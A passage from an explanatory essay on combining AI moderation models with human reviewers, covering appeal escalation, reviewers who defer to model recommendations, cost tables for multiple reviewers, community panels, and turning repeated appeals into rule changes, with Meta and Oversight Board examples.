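An AI moderator could judge each removed post once without the user's explanation and once with it, then escalate the appeal if the explanation changed the result. It should also escalate any appeal whose explanation includes something a reviewer can check, such as a link to the podcast that a clip came from. Some abusive users would learn what to write, but they would only get a human review. People should also review a smaller random sample of the remaining appeals, in case the model has learned to ignore good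 explanations.

### Reviewers who follow the model

Human review adds little if the reviewer just approves what the software suggests. Return to the posts that scored 0.9 although only 41% broke the rules. A reviewer who is independently wrong 20% of the time brings the cost down from 2.95 to 2.41. Now suppose the reviewer sees the model's recommendation to remove and accepts it half the time without thinking. That reviewer will wrongly remove 60% of the permitted posts and wrongly leave up 10% of the violations, so the cost is:

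1 + 5 × 0.59 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.41 × 0.1 = 3.18

This is worse than removing everything automatically. The company would be paying people to make its decisions look more careful than they are.

The simplest precaution is to hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer can still see useful facts the model has found, such as what a new word means in that country. Companies can also mix in posts the model is known to have misjudged and measure how often reviewers notice the errors. If a reviewer hardly ever disagrees with the model, either the model happened to be right about those cases or the reviewer isn't really checking them.

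Slowing moderators down may also help. *HateBuffer* (Park, 2025) studied changing the hateful text that moderators see, to protect their mental health, and suggests that this also creates "positive friction" that makes moderation more thoughtful. Changing the text seems a poor fit for reclaimed slurs, though, because moderators need the exact word to judge how the speaker meant it.

### Second opinions and community panels

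Several independent reviewers make fewer mistakes than one, but the extra opinions are not always worth their cost. The table assumes that each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, that the majority decides and that p is one third. In the last column, both kinds of mistake are ten times as harmful, as they might be for a post with a very large audience.

| Reviewers | Majority wrong | Cost, ordinary post | Cost, post with ten times the stakes |
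|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| One | 20% | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| Three | 10.4% | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Five | 5.8% | 5.4 | 8.9 |

It is best to assign one reviewer to an ordinary post and five to an important one. Meta has a similar system, called Dynamic Multi Review, and says it varies the number of reviews with factors such as a post's views and potential for harm.

Having several reviewers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Five people following the same outdated slur list would all have removed "tugeges". Adding different kinds of reviewer is more useful than adding more of the same kind, and this is the best argument for panels drawn from the communities a word targets. Such a panel would have understood at once why a drag queen was using a Greek slur about herself.

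But panels are slow and expensive, and they ask people to spend their time reading abuse of their own group. Members often disagree even when they understand a post, so two panels of five might reach different decisions. Convening a panel for a single comment makes little sense. It is much more valuable when the platform uses its answer to guide a rule, because one discussion of when a word is acceptable might settle how to treat 10,000 later posts. The platform should pay the members, include people of different ages and subgroups, and publish how the members split as well as what they recommended. The platform should still make the final decision, because it has to answer for it.

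### Turning repeated cases into better rules

Reviewers need a way to say that a rule is wrong. If they can only choose between "violates" and "doesn't violate", a reviewer who thinks a listed word has become harmless must either break the guidance or enforce a rule they believe is mistaken. Meta's moderators could also select only one violation per post, so the records gave little indication that a case fell between two rules. A third answer, "violates the guidance, but the guidance looks wrong", would have given the Kenyan moderator who rejected the "tugeges" appeal a way to report a problem with the guidance.

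The platform can then decide in advance how many such answers are enough to involve the policy team. It could also stop automatically removing a word whenever at least half of the first 20 appeals succeed. If only one in ten of those appeals deserved to succeed, chance alone would trigger this rule about seven times in a million, so false alarms would be rare. A similar rule for banned images would have stopped the automatic removal of the Colombian cartoon.

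Meta has resisted a similar idea. The Board suggested using past overturn rates to decide how strictly to treat posts waiting for cross-check, and Meta replied that this could mean presuming a violation before the review, for example because of a post's language. That objection is fair when applied to treating all Arabic posts with more suspicion, but it is much weaker against suspending a single entry on a slur list, because doing so requires no assumption about any user and makes removal less likely.

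Once a case reaches the policy team, a temporary answer within days is usually better than a perfect one after a year. The team could stop automatic removal at once, ask regional staff and a panel about the word, and then write an exception or take the word off the list. For a new insult such as the teapot, it could add a narrow ban with an expiry date. Either way, the platform should tell the users whose cases prompted the change and restore any posts it removed under the old rule.

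Companies may soon get more specific advice, because the Oversight Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. In October 2026 it asked for public comments in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) on questions including how to route posts and escalate them to people. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. It could usefully ask Meta how often reviewers overrule the models, and whether they do so more often when they decide without first seeing the model's answer.
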